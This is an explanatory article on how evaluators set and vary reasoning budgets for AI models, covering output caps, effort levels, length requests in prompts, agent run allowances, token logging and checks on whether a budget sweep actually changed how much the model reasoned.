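# Whether AI models use the reasoning budget an evaluation allows

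## What a reasoning budget is and why models leave it unused

A reasoning budget is the amount of text, time or work that someone lets an AI model use on a problem before it has to answer. A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Older chat models started their answer with the first token. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, try approaches, check steps and backtrack in writing before they answer. The tokens they produce in this working are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, depending on the problem. Customers pay for them as output, although they can't see the raw text.

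Many evaluations now test agents. An agent is a model that works over many steps with tools such as a command line, inside software (the scaffold) that runs its commands and returns the results. The full record of one agent run on one task is a trajectory. Agent budgets look much larger than budgets for single answers, partly because they count more kinds of text. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per trajectory on their main benchmarks, counting both the model's input and its output. Within that total, each call to the model could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens.

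Evaluators limit how much a model can use on each task to keep tests affordable and comparable. The limit may be on turns, tokens, time or money, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The allowed budget is the most a model may use on a task, and the used budget is what it actually uses. To find out whether more reasoning would raise a score, an evaluator runs a budget sweep, which tests the same model on the same tasks several times and changes only the allowed budget. The slope of the scores plotted against the allowed budget shows the return to extra reasoning only if the used budget also rose.

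### How a model ends its own reasoning

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model's vocabulary includes an end-of-thinking marker. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) describes how this marker competes with all the other tokens for the next position. For most of the reasoning, the software picks an ordinary token. When it eventually picks the marker, the reasoning ends and the tokens that follow are the answer.

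Write $p_t$ for the marker's probability at position $t$, given the question and everything generated so far. For a given line of reasoning, the chance that it is still running after $n$ tokens is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

The evaluator's limit is not part of this product. It is a setting in the serving software that stops generation at a given token count, and the model's input normally doesn't mention it. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens doesn't change any $p_t$, so a marker that would come up at token 6,000 comes up there under either limit.

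The exception is a limit that the evaluator writes into the prompt, because $p_t$ depends partly on the prompt, but even then the effect can be weak. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to keep its reasoning to a stated length on grade-school mathematics problems. When the requested length increased fourfold, from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the average reasoning length increased by a factor of about 1.7, from 433 to 735 tokens.

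Training determines where the marker becomes likely, and developers can move that point a long way. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was still reasoning when it reached its 40,960-token context limit on 60% of attempts at a coding benchmark. The team inserted the marker at 30,000 tokens in reasoning the model had generated, then trained the model further so that it learned from the marker and the end of the response but not from the reasoning. The share of runs that never closed their reasoning fell to 0.1%, and the benchmark score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. Brown and colleagues trained the model to produce the marker earlier, once its answer had stopped changing. This cut Qwen3-4B's average response on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 4,829 tokens to 2,904 and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

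Some models don't reliably produce the marker. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 that, on a non-trivial fraction of prompts, kept reasoning until they were cut off. The report suggests, explicitly as a guess, that the cause is too little reinforcement learning at the smallest sizes. For such a model, a higher limit does mean more reasoning, but probably not better answers.

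Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) point out in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* that users cannot directly control how long a model reasons, because the model's own output ends the reasoning. Users can only intervene in the generation itself, for instance by budget forcing, which blocks the end-of-reasoning marker or inserts it early.

There is little evidence that further work would be pointless when a model stops reasoning. Brown and colleagues tested whether the marker's probability in the original Qwen3-4B, measured at points along a piece of reasoning, could identify where the current answer was correct and would stay correct. Among points at the same token count, it scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After their training, the score was above 0.80. In the same experiments, models also stopped later than they needed to. In 87.8%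 of traces, the model reached a correct answer that never changed again before the response was complete, typically about a fifth of the way through. These are small models working on mathematics problems that they mostly solve. When a model gets a problem wrong, we can infer little from its stopping about what another 20,000 tokens would have done.

### Voluntary stops and truncation

A run can end in a voluntary stop or in truncation. In a voluntary stop, the model ends the run before reaching any limit by generating the end-of-thinking marker and then answering or, if it is an agent, submitting its work. The term "voluntary" does not imply that the model has a will. In truncation, a cap cuts the run off while the model is still working. OpenAI's interface labels a truncated response "incomplete" and gives the token limit as the reason. Truncation can happen before the model produces any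 visible answer, and the customer then pays for the reasoning without receiving an answer.

With a cap of 512 tokens, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found 99.0% accuracy among the 37.4% of runs that stopped by themselves and 31.8% among those the cap cut off. Some of that gap is a selection effect, since models finish easy problems sooner, but a run that is cut off may also contain no finished answer to grade.

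Suppose a model with no token limit would use 6,000 tokens on a problem before answering. An evaluator runs it under three limits.

| Allowed budget | Used budget | How the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | Truncation |
| 16,000 | 6,000 | Voluntary stop |
| 64,000 | 6,000 | Voluntary stop |

The first increase lets the model finish and may well turn a failure into a success. The second, from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, has no effect, so any difference between those two scores comes from the randomness of sampling.

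Models stop at different lengths on different problems in a real benchmark, so average token use levels off gradually as the cap rises. Brown and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 under a series of caps. The average response used 3,115 tokens with a cap of 4,096, 4,198 with a cap of 8,192, and 4,869 with a cap of 16,384. The last doubling raised the cap by 8,192 tokens, but average use rose by only 671. Apart from sampling noise, that increase came entirely from responses that the lower cap had cut off, since raising the cap doesn't lengthen responses that had already ended. Accuracy still rose from 93.47% to 95.73% over the same step because the longest responses could finish.

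Verma's sweep used easier problems and no separate reasoning phase, and its caps ranged from one that truncated every response to one that truncated almost none. With a cap of 8 tokens, Qwen3-8B was truncated every time and scored 0.08%. At 512 tokens, 3.0% of responses were truncated and the score was 92.04%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were truncated and the score was 93.18%. Because almost every response finishes within 1,024 tokens, raising the cap further, even to a million tokens, would have almost no effect.

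### Mistaking an unused allowance for a limit of the model

A sweep is nominal when the allowed budget rises but the amount of reasoning the model does hardly increases. The flat scores from such a sweep are not evidence about whether more reasoning would help the model on these tasks, because the model hardly reasoned any longer at the higher budgets.

It does support the narrower claim that giving the model a larger budget, and changing nothing else, leaves its score the same. That may be enough for someone choosing a token limit for a product, but it is close to useless for estimating what the model is capable of, and the two claims are easily confused. Verma's experiment with requested lengths is a mild example. Accuracy stayed roughly level (92.0% at the smallest request, 89.3% at the largest). The length of the reasoning changed by 70%, though it fell well short of the request, and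 the model had little left to gain on these problems. The book nevertheless concludes that asking for more reasoning changed neither the length of the reasoning nor the answer.

McFadyen and colleagues note that when a larger budget raises an agent's score only slightly, extra computation may not help in that setting, or the evaluation's design may be limiting the model through turn limits, timeouts, poor handling of long histories or too few chances to revise an answer. In their own results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points, and they do not rule out larger gains under a different set-up.

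AISI, which ran its cyber tests with the security company Irregular, reports that until recently extra budget rarely changed results, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, and then plateaued. From November 2025, newer models began to make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

AISI's estimates of time horizons show most clearly how much results can now depend on the budget. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given probability, here 80%. AISI had been estimating horizons for cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task. It deliberately kept the budget low so that it could compare models from different years, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can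 do. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimated trend in horizons over the previous year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate. When AISI described its task suite earlier in the year, the longest task took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the figure is extrapolated from a curve fitted to shorter tasks. The evidence that larger budgets help is much stronger, since agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens.

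These numbers show the harm done by setting a cap too low. A nominal sweep can produce the same underestimate with a high cap. If AISI had raised the limit to 50 million tokens but its agents had still submitted an answer and stopped after 2 million, the estimate would have stayed near 2 hours, and the 50-million-token label would have made it look like the most the models could do. The cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed had some protection against this because the model learned whether it had completed the task, so a wrong answer did not have to end the run. In an evaluation without such feedback, an agent can submit a wrong answer early and leave most of its budget unused.

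## What each budget setting controls

Evaluators can vary five settings that are all called a "budget": a cap on output, a budget for reasoning tokens alone, an effort level, a length request in the prompt, and a total allowance for an agent's run. Some of these force the model to stop, while others only influence when it stops and may have little or no effect.

| Setting | Does the model see it? | Can it make reasoning longer? | What it cannot do |
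|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Normally no | Only in runs that a lower cap was cutting off | Keep a model working after it has stopped |
| Reasoning-token budget | Varies by provider | Mainly in runs that a lower budget was cutting off | Make the model use the whole amount |
| Effort level | Yes, where the provider writes it into the prompt | Yes | Fix an amount |
| Length request in the prompt | Yes | Sometimes | Guarantee that the model complies |
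| Allowance for an agent's run | Only if someone shows it to the model | It permits more calls, not longer reasoning in each | Prevent an agent from submitting early |

### Output caps

An output cap limits everything the model generates in one response. OpenAI's parameter, `max_output_tokens`, counts the reasoning, the visible answer and some formatting tokens that the customer never sees. Anthropic's equivalent is `max_tokens`.

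The model reasons before it answers, so a tight token cap can leave no room for an answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics with its reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens. Every response hit the cap before the model began its answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. With the reasoning mode off, accuracy under the same cap was 51.55%. Verma warns against reading this as a comparison of the two modes, because only the non-reasoning mode had room to answer.

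Providers also cap response length. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, written when Claude Opus 4.7 was the newest Opus model, gives limits of 128,000 tokens per response for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and 64,000 for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. An option for batch jobs raised the limit to 300,000 for some models. An evaluation that tests increasing budgets within single responses cannot go past these limits. The context window, the total text a model can handle at once, also limits response length, and OpenAI marks a response that reaches it with the same "incomplete" status.

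OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer when starting out with its models, then adjusting once typical use is known. In Verma's more exact procedure, the evaluator sets aside some tasks for calibration and raises the cap until truncation is close to zero and the score is within a preset tolerance of its plateau. The result holds only for that model, task, prompt and reasoning mode.

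### Budgets for reasoning tokens alone

A reasoning-token budget limits only the tokens a model uses for reasoning, not those in its answer. Anthropic's version was a parameter called `budget_tokens`, which normally had to be lower than `max_tokens`. Anthropic warned that Claude might not use the whole budget, "especially at ranges above 32k". A published score labelled "64k thinking budget" from one of these models therefore shows how many reasoning tokens the model could use, but little about how many it did use.

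Anthropic has deprecated the parameter on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and setting it on Opus 4.7 or later models returns an error. Repeating an old Claude sweep on these later models therefore requires a different control.

With an open-weight model, an evaluator can implement this kind of budget directly, using the part of budget forcing that cuts reasoning short. The reasoning never exceeds the limit, and unlike with an output cap, the model still gives an answer to grade, based on the reasoning it has done so far.

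### Effort levels

An effort level is a word, such as "low" or "high", that inclines the model to reason less or more. Effort levels are now the main control over reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, which covers the Claude 5 models of 2026, describes five levels and calls them "soft guidance". At low, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. At medium, it may skip reasoning for simple queries. At high, the default, it almost always reasons. At xhigh, it always reasons at length. At max, it always reasons, with no limit on depth, but there is no minimum either, so it can still stop early. Some models don't offer every level.

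The model sees the effort level, which Anthropic says becomes part of the prompt. Providers charge less to reuse the processed opening of an earlier prompt than to process it again, but only if the text is unchanged, so changing the effort level prevents reuse. Changing `budget_tokens` also prevented it, so older models may have seen that number in some form, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

A version of OpenAI's guide that covers GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) lists seven possible values: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol rejects both "none" and "minimal". At any level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, so the amount of reasoning at "high" varies by task. It also need not match the amount another model uses at "high".

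Default settings also differ between models, so running two models at their defaults doesn't make them comparable. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page from the GPT-5.1 generation, lists the default as "none" for GPT-5.1 and "medium" for earlier models, with "high" as the only option for GPT-5 Pro. An evaluator who compared GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at their defaults would have tested GPT-5 with reasoning and GPT-5.1 without it.

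OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, separate from effort, in which the model does more work on each request and OpenAI bills for all of it. Two runs at the same effort level can therefore have very different used budgets, so an evaluator needs to record both the mode and the effort level.

Other developers' models have similar controls. In one test in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at medium effort. For open-weight models, the hosting company Doubleword's documentation, *Reasoning effort*, lists all seven levels for Kimi K3.1 Pro and at least the lowest four for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A host can accept seven labels without the model behaving differently at each one. Users can also turn off reasoning in Qwen models by typing a command into the prompt.

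The effort setting is usually the best available way to increase the number of reasoning tokens a closed model uses, because it influences when the model stops on its own. But a sweep over effort levels has at most a handful of points, the evaluator can learn how far apart they are only by counting tokens afterwards, and effort can't be raised past the top level.

### Length requests in the prompt

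An evaluator can also ask the model to use a specific number of tokens. The evidence that this works is poor, although it looks like the most precise control.

The most detailed comparison is from early 2025. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples and compared several ways of controlling how long it reasoned. They scored each method on a metric called control:

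$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}\left(a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max}\right)$$

Here $A$ is a set of test runs at different settings, $a$ is the average number of reasoning tokens in a run, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that number is within the limits and 0 otherwise. Control is the share of runs that stayed within their limits. The team usually set only an upper limit.

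| Method | Control | Best score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% |
| Prompt to think for a short or long time | 50% | 36.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt, enforced | 100% | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt, enforced | 100% | 36.7% |
| Resampling until the reasoning is short enough | 100% | 40.0% |
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |

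AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The scores are less informative than the control figures, because the team trained separate versions of the model to follow token and step limits. Budget forcing also reached its top score by adding "Wait" to lengthen the reasoning, which none of the other methods did.

The 40% for token limits flatters the method. In the training data, each example carried an instruction such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens" that matched its real length. The team then tested five limits:

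| Limit stated in the prompt | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 7,939 | 7,158 | 8,263 | 7,108 | 7,500 |
| Tokens used when software enforced the limit | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,031 | 5,664 | 6,330 |
| Score without enforcement | 26.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% |

The limit rose sixteenfold, but the model used no more tokens. Only the runs with limits of 8,192 and 16,384 passed, because those limits were above what the model used anyway. A model that ignored the instruction completely would have scored the same 40%. With only an upper limit, the control metric can't show whether changing the limit changes token use, and it counts a run as a success whenever the limit is higher than what the model would use anyway. Even when the limit was enforced and control was 100%, the setting had little effect at the top of the range, where doubling the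 limit from 8,192 to 16,384 added only 666 tokens.

The scores in the last row rise steadily with the stated limit, but the model did no extra reasoning at the higher limits, so extra reasoning can't explain the rise. The whole rise is four problems out of 30, which could easily be chance.

Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's inability to count tokens, so they divided the reasoning into steps and had the model count those down as it wrote ("64 steps left", "63 steps left"). The model often continued into negative numbers, and it used 123 steps when told to use 16. When software ended the reasoning at zero, the model wrote longer steps under tighter limits, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256. Raising the step limit sixteenfold increased the number of reasoning tokens about fivefold. The 60% control score is based on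 allowing 100 tokens per step and checking whether the total stayed within that allowance.

Vague requests also failed to reliably control reasoning length on the hardest problems. On AIME, the model used 6,109 tokens with no request, 9,651 when told to think for a long time, and 8,033 when told to think for a short time, so asking for less thinking produced more than not asking at all. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the requests changed the length as intended (2,537 tokens for short, 3,298 with no request, 3,875 for long).

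Those results come from one small fine-tuned model. The partial response that Verma found in Qwen3-8B, which its developer trained to reason, also appeared in a larger Qwen3 model:

| Requested limit | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tokens used | 433 | 667 | 735 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens used | 397 | 479 | 565 |

Qwen3-8B exceeded the tightest limit on 82.5% of problems and the loosest on 15.7%. A model that uses 735 tokens when told to stay under 1,024 has done what the prompt asked, though Verma counts this as a 28% undershoot and therefore a failure to follow the request. A stated limit gives a model no reason to think for longer, so raising it is a poor way to test the effects of longer reasoning.

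A budget can also be a target that the model is told to use up. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, wanted models to reason for too long, so their prompt stated a budget and added "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". They tested nine models, using budgets of up to several thousand tokens for Claude and the open-weight models and the built-in effort levels for OpenAI's. All nine reasoned for longer when the budget or level was higher, but not in proportion, and the team describes the correlation as modest. They therefore plotted accuracy against the average length of the actual reasoning at each requested budget, which is the right approach when the setting controls length so loosely.

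The same study shows why sorting existing runs by length can't replace a sweep that changes a setting. In a second set-up, the prompt mentioned no budget, and the researchers sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. On a set of logic puzzles, o3-mini's accuracy rose with length when the researchers raised the effort level, but fell with length when they compared responses of naturally different lengths. This is probably because the longer responses to a given question tend to be those where the model had difficulty. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own resampling results, where accuracy also fell as the permitted length rose.

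Anthropic also notes that the effect of prompt steering can depend on the exact wording. It recommends that developers change the effort level first, and that they compare token use and answer quality with and without the added text.

### Allowances for an agent's whole run

Agents need a further limit because one run contains many calls to the model. Usually the scaffold keeps a running total and ends the run when it reaches the allowance. The model knows about the total only if the scaffold tells it. (Evaluators can also tell agents about time limits.)

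Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a budget for a whole agent run, covering reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The model receives a running countdown so that it can set priorities and finish in an orderly way as the budget runs down. The feature was in public beta on Opus 4.7, under a version dated March 13, 2026. A separate setting, effort, controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step.

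The countdown tells the model how many tokens remain, so it no longer has to keep count itself, as Muennighoff's model did. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, describes the task budget as advisory and not a hard cap, so an evaluator who needs a firm limit has to enforce one in the scaffold as well. A countdown also changes the behaviour under test. Its documented purpose is to help an agent finish within its budget, and a model that sees 200,000 tokens left may choose a different plan from one that sees no count. Results with and without a visible countdown therefore belong in separate sweeps.

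An agent's budgets are nested, and a sweep usually changes only one of them. In the AISI runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the 16,000 reasoning tokens allowed per call were about 0.3% of even the smallest total allowance, 5 million tokens. Raising the total from 5 million to 30 million lets the agent make more calls, but it doesn't let the model reason for longer before any one action. If a step needed 40,000 tokens of reasoning, the model would have to split the work over several calls and carry the intermediate results forward, however large the total.

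The total also buys fewer calls than it seems to, because it counts input. Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the scaffold sends the full history again with every call. The first call then costs about 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the $n$-th $2{,}000n$. After $n$ calls the run has used

$$2{,}000\,(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = 1{,}000\,n(n+1)$$

tokens. An allowance of 5 million pays for about 70 calls and one of 30 million for about 172. Six times the budget buys roughly two and a half times the calls. Scaffolds that shorten the history do better than this, but whenever an allowance counts repeated input, an evaluator should record the number of calls and the reasoning tokens separately from the total.

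Another setting controls how much of a model's earlier reasoning stays in its input. By default, GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, but older OpenAI models don't. Keeping this reasoning lets a model build on it, but also uses up any budget that counts input tokens. The setting matters most when the evaluator sends an agent more messages after its first attempt.

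### Settings that fail silently

When a provider rejects a setting with an error, as Anthropic does with `budget_tokens` on newer models, the evaluator knows immediately that the setting did not take effect. A setting that the provider accepts and then ignores is riskier because the evaluator may not notice.

Dai and Fan faced this problem in a study of how far 205 models can count identical items. They compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and included only the 77 pairs "in which disabling verifiably took effect". Reasoning made no difference to the median counting limit, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The check was essential to this result because any "off" runs that were still reasoning would have made the two settings look more alike than they were.

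Dai and Fan also document directly that some models ignore temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of sampling. Of the 33 models that offer no control over it, the 27 from OpenAI reject the parameter, while at least one Google model and some recent Claude models accept it but ignore it. A reasoning setting can fail in the same way, so a successful request doesn't prove that the setting worked.

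Software between the evaluator and the model can also change a setting. According to its documentation, Docker's agent software converts a token budget to adaptive thinking for Claude models that support only adaptive thinking, and logs a warning. An evaluator who tested budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens with one of these models might therefore run the same configuration three times and could only tell from the log. The software also treats "minimal" effort as "low" on Claude.

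Resellers can also substitute the model. Dai and Fan tested one that sold access under Claude, GPT and Grok names. Every Claude name they scanned produced the same pattern of wrong answers, and the pattern for the GPT and Grok names matched that of one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that a single model served all the names in each group. An effort sweep through this reseller would have tested whichever model it was running.

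Checking for reasoning text isn't enough to catch these failures, because a service can return an empty reasoning block whether or not the model reasoned. Doubleword warns that a Qwen model with reasoning switched off may still return an empty block, for compatibility. Opus 4.7 by default returns one after it has reasoned, because Anthropic withholds the text while charging for the tokens. The billed token count is a better check, and a short trial at the lowest and highest settings will show whether the count changes.

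### Choosing a setting

For someone deciding how to configure a product, the right setting to test is the one the product will use. This is normally an effort level with an output cap high enough that responses rarely reach it.

An enforced reasoning-token budget is the best way to measure how a model performs with less reasoning, because it fixes the amount of reasoning and still lets the model answer. It requires control over generation, which in practice means an open-weight model. On a closed model, evaluators can use lower effort levels instead. A low output cap is a bad substitute because it can cut off the answer as well as the reasoning, so a lower score could come from either.

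It is harder to test whether more reasoning would help, because a cap can only shorten reasoning. On a closed model, the evaluator should raise the effort level, set the output cap high enough that it doesn't cut the model off, and plot scores against tokens used. A prompt that sets a target length can extend the range of token use a little further, but it also changes the task. With open weights, the evaluator can also prevent the model from ending its reasoning.

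To reach its best performance, an agent needs a high total allowance, a high per-call limit and a high effort level, because a low value for any one of them can limit the effect of the other two. The scaffold also has to give the agent a reason to continue after its first submission.

Length requests and visible countdowns suit a separate test of how well a model manages a budget it knows about. The result of that test is the gap between the requested budget and the budget used. Evaluators should report this gap separately for tight and loose budgets, since staying under a generous limit takes no skill.

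## Measuring the tokens used and checking the sweep

Whichever setting an evaluator varies, they need the logs to tell whether the model reasoned more at the higher values. Providers return most of the necessary token counts with every response but define them differently, and some accounting mistakes are large enough to reverse a conclusion.

### Which tokens to log

A provider's API attaches a usage record, a short list of token counts, to each response. It is best to store the whole record for every call and compute totals later, because different questions need different totals.

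| Tokens | Source of the count | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Usage record | Cost, and allowances that count input |
| Cached input | Usage record | Cost |
| Reasoning | Usage record where it has a separate count, otherwise an estimate | Used budget |
| Visible output | Usage record, after removing any reasoning tokens | Used budget under an output cap |
| Tool results | The evaluator's own count of the text each tool returned | Explaining why input grew |
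| Grader | Usage record of the model that marks the answers | The evaluator's bill |

In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) tested six models from six providers on a game in which one copy of a model asks yes/no questions to work out which Wikipedia paragraph a second copy is looking at. The providers count tokens differently. OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in its output count, but xAI reports them separately. Adding the two numbers therefore counts OpenAI's reasoning twice, while using the output count alone leaves out xAI's reasoning, which would have understated the project's xAI costs by about 90%. The difference is easy to spot when a record has more reasoning tokens than output tokens, as in one xAI record with 3,853 reasoning tokens and 308 output tokens. Any comparison between providers needs counts that don't overlap, so Potash converted every provider's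 records to that form.

Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have processed before. Caching affects the bill but not the amount of text the model receives. In Potash's largest games, the same workload used about 2 million cached tokens per game at Anthropic, 1.3 million at Google and 127,000 at OpenAI, so a comparison in dollars would partly measure differences in caching. The Anthropic figure also exceeds Potash's general estimate of 1.39 million total input tokens per game, probably because Claude's tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens. Token counts are therefore safest for comparing runs of the same model.

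An agent's tool results become part of the input for the next call and usually for every later call. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, using a scaffold that sends the full history with each call. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. Because so much input is repeated, the log needs separate columns for the number of calls and the reasoning tokens.

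The grader's tokens shouldn't count toward the budget used, because the model under test didn't use them. But if the agent receives the grader's verdict, that text becomes part of the agent's input.

Recording missing token counts as zero can also distort averages. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 990 tokens on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 under a limit of 1,024, 3,959 under 4,096 and 7,919 under 8,192, with no correct answers at any of these limits. Each average is 29/30 of the limit, to the nearest token. The most likely explanation is that 29 responses reached the limit and one was recorded as zero, perhaps because the request failed. The error here is only about 3%, but an unreliable provider could produce many more zeros. Failed calls should be logged as missing rather than as zero.

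### When the reasoning is hidden or summarised

Gema and colleagues took the reasoning token counts for OpenAI's models from the usage record, and for open-weight models they counted the tokens in the reasoning part of the response. Claude's API gave them the full text of the reasoning but no separate count, so they ran the text through the tokenizer of OpenAI's o1 model. The resulting lengths are approximate because o1 and Claude divide text differently, but if the error is a constant percentage, it doesn't affect comparisons between budgets for the same model.

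The method fails when the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, because the count is then the length of the summary. It also fails on Opus 4.7 with its default settings, which return an empty reasoning block. In both cases the evaluator can subtract the tokens in the visible answer and any tool calls from the billed output tokens. The remainder includes some formatting tokens but is usually close enough.

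When even that is impossible, evaluators can use the total number of output tokens. This tends to understate how much a model responds to its budget, because the answer adds a similar number of tokens to every run.

### How each run ended

A token count alone doesn't show whether a model finished or reached its token limit. The API returns a stop reason with each response, and the evaluator should save it next to the counts. The names for these reasons vary. Potash found `stop`, `end_turn` and `STOP` for responses that ended normally, and `max_tokens`, `MAX_TOKENS` and `length` for truncated ones.

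Potash's software originally recognised a cut-off reply only by Anthropic's lower-case spelling, `max_tokens`. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, running at high effort, sometimes used up its entire output limit of 64,000 tokens before finishing a reply. The software didn't recognise `MAX_TOKENS`, so it searched the unfinished text for something that looked like a move and played that. In one case it sent the other copy the question "How many of those are there?" The error affected 96 calls in 33 of 68 games, including the eight largest, all of which Gemini lost. After Potash fixed the check and reran the model at medium effort, it won six of those eight. Because the effort level also changed, the two results don't isolate the effect of the bug, but the original zero clearly didn't measure the model's ability. The corrected software accepts every known spelling and warns when it meets a new one.

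Evaluations of agents need a record for each call and another for the whole run, because an agent can stop voluntarily even though the per-call limit truncated several of its earlier calls. A run can also end because the agent used up its total allowance, reached a turn limit or timed out, or because the provider refused the request. Two of Potash's providers rejected prompts that contained particular Wikipedia paragraphs, on subjects such as Taiwan's navy. Logging a refusal as a very short run lowers average token use for a reason unrelated to the budget.

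When old data lack a stop reason, response length can serve as a proxy. *The Coupling Tax* does this in part of its analysis, counting a response as having stopped by itself if it is shorter than 95% of the cap. This misclassifies the few responses that finish just under the cap.

The log should also record the cap that actually applied. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a sweep from 256 to 4,096 reasoning tokens plus an "uncapped" condition, but every condition had a ceiling of 10,000 total tokens. The paper states this limit, but a reader who saw only the label on a chart might mistake a result capped at 10,000 tokens for the model's performance with no limit.

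### Variation between runs of the same task

Sampling makes every run different, and for agents the differences are large. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on each problem, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. Smith's summary includes only this figure, which is an extreme. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The spread was wider on the more expensive problems.

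Using more tokens on the same task didn't reliably improve accuracy. When the team ranked each problem's four runs by token use, accuracy rose modestly from the lowest to the second lowest and then levelled off. In the runs that used more tokens, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often, so some of the additional tokens came from repeated work.

A mean hides variation in token use between runs. If nine runs use 1 million tokens each and the tenth uses 30 million, the mean is 3.9 million, which is not close to what any of them used. An evaluator comparing two budgets could mistake one such run for an effect of the larger budget. Running each task several times at every setting, and reporting the median and spread as well as the mean, makes that mistake much less likely.

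### Four checks

Four calculations show whether a sweep changed the amount of reasoning. Let $B_k$ be the allowed budget at setting $k$, $u_{jk}$ the average used budget on task $j$ at that setting, and $\bar{u}_k$ the average of $u_{jk}$ over all tasks. Both budgets must count the same kinds of token.

The use ratio is the fraction of the allowance that the model used:

$$\text{use ratio}_k = \frac{\bar{u}_k}{B_k}$$

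A low value means that the allowed budget is a poor measure of how much the model reasoned. This isn't a fault in itself, since a generous cap is supposed to leave some tokens unused. A value near 1 means that the cap probably truncated many runs.

The share at cap counts those runs directly:

$$\text{share at cap}_k = \frac{\text{runs that ended by truncation at setting } k}{\text{all runs at setting } k}$$

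This check also limits how much a higher cap could help. If the model doesn't know about the cap, raising it affects only the truncated runs. Apart from sampling noise, therefore,

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \text{share at cap} \times (1 - \text{accuracy of the truncated runs}).$$

If 4% of runs reached the cap, no higher cap can add more than 4 percentage points.

The within-task slope measures how strongly use responds to the budget on the same task. Between two settings it is

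$$s_j = \frac{\ln u_{j,k+1} - \ln u_{j,k}}{\ln B_{k+1} - \ln B_k},$$

and the evaluator averages it over tasks. A slope of 1 means that doubling the budget doubles the use, and a slope of 0 means that use doesn't change. With more than two settings, a regression of $\ln u_{jk}$ on $\ln B_k$ with a separate intercept for each task gives one overall slope, though the slopes for individual steps are often more informative.

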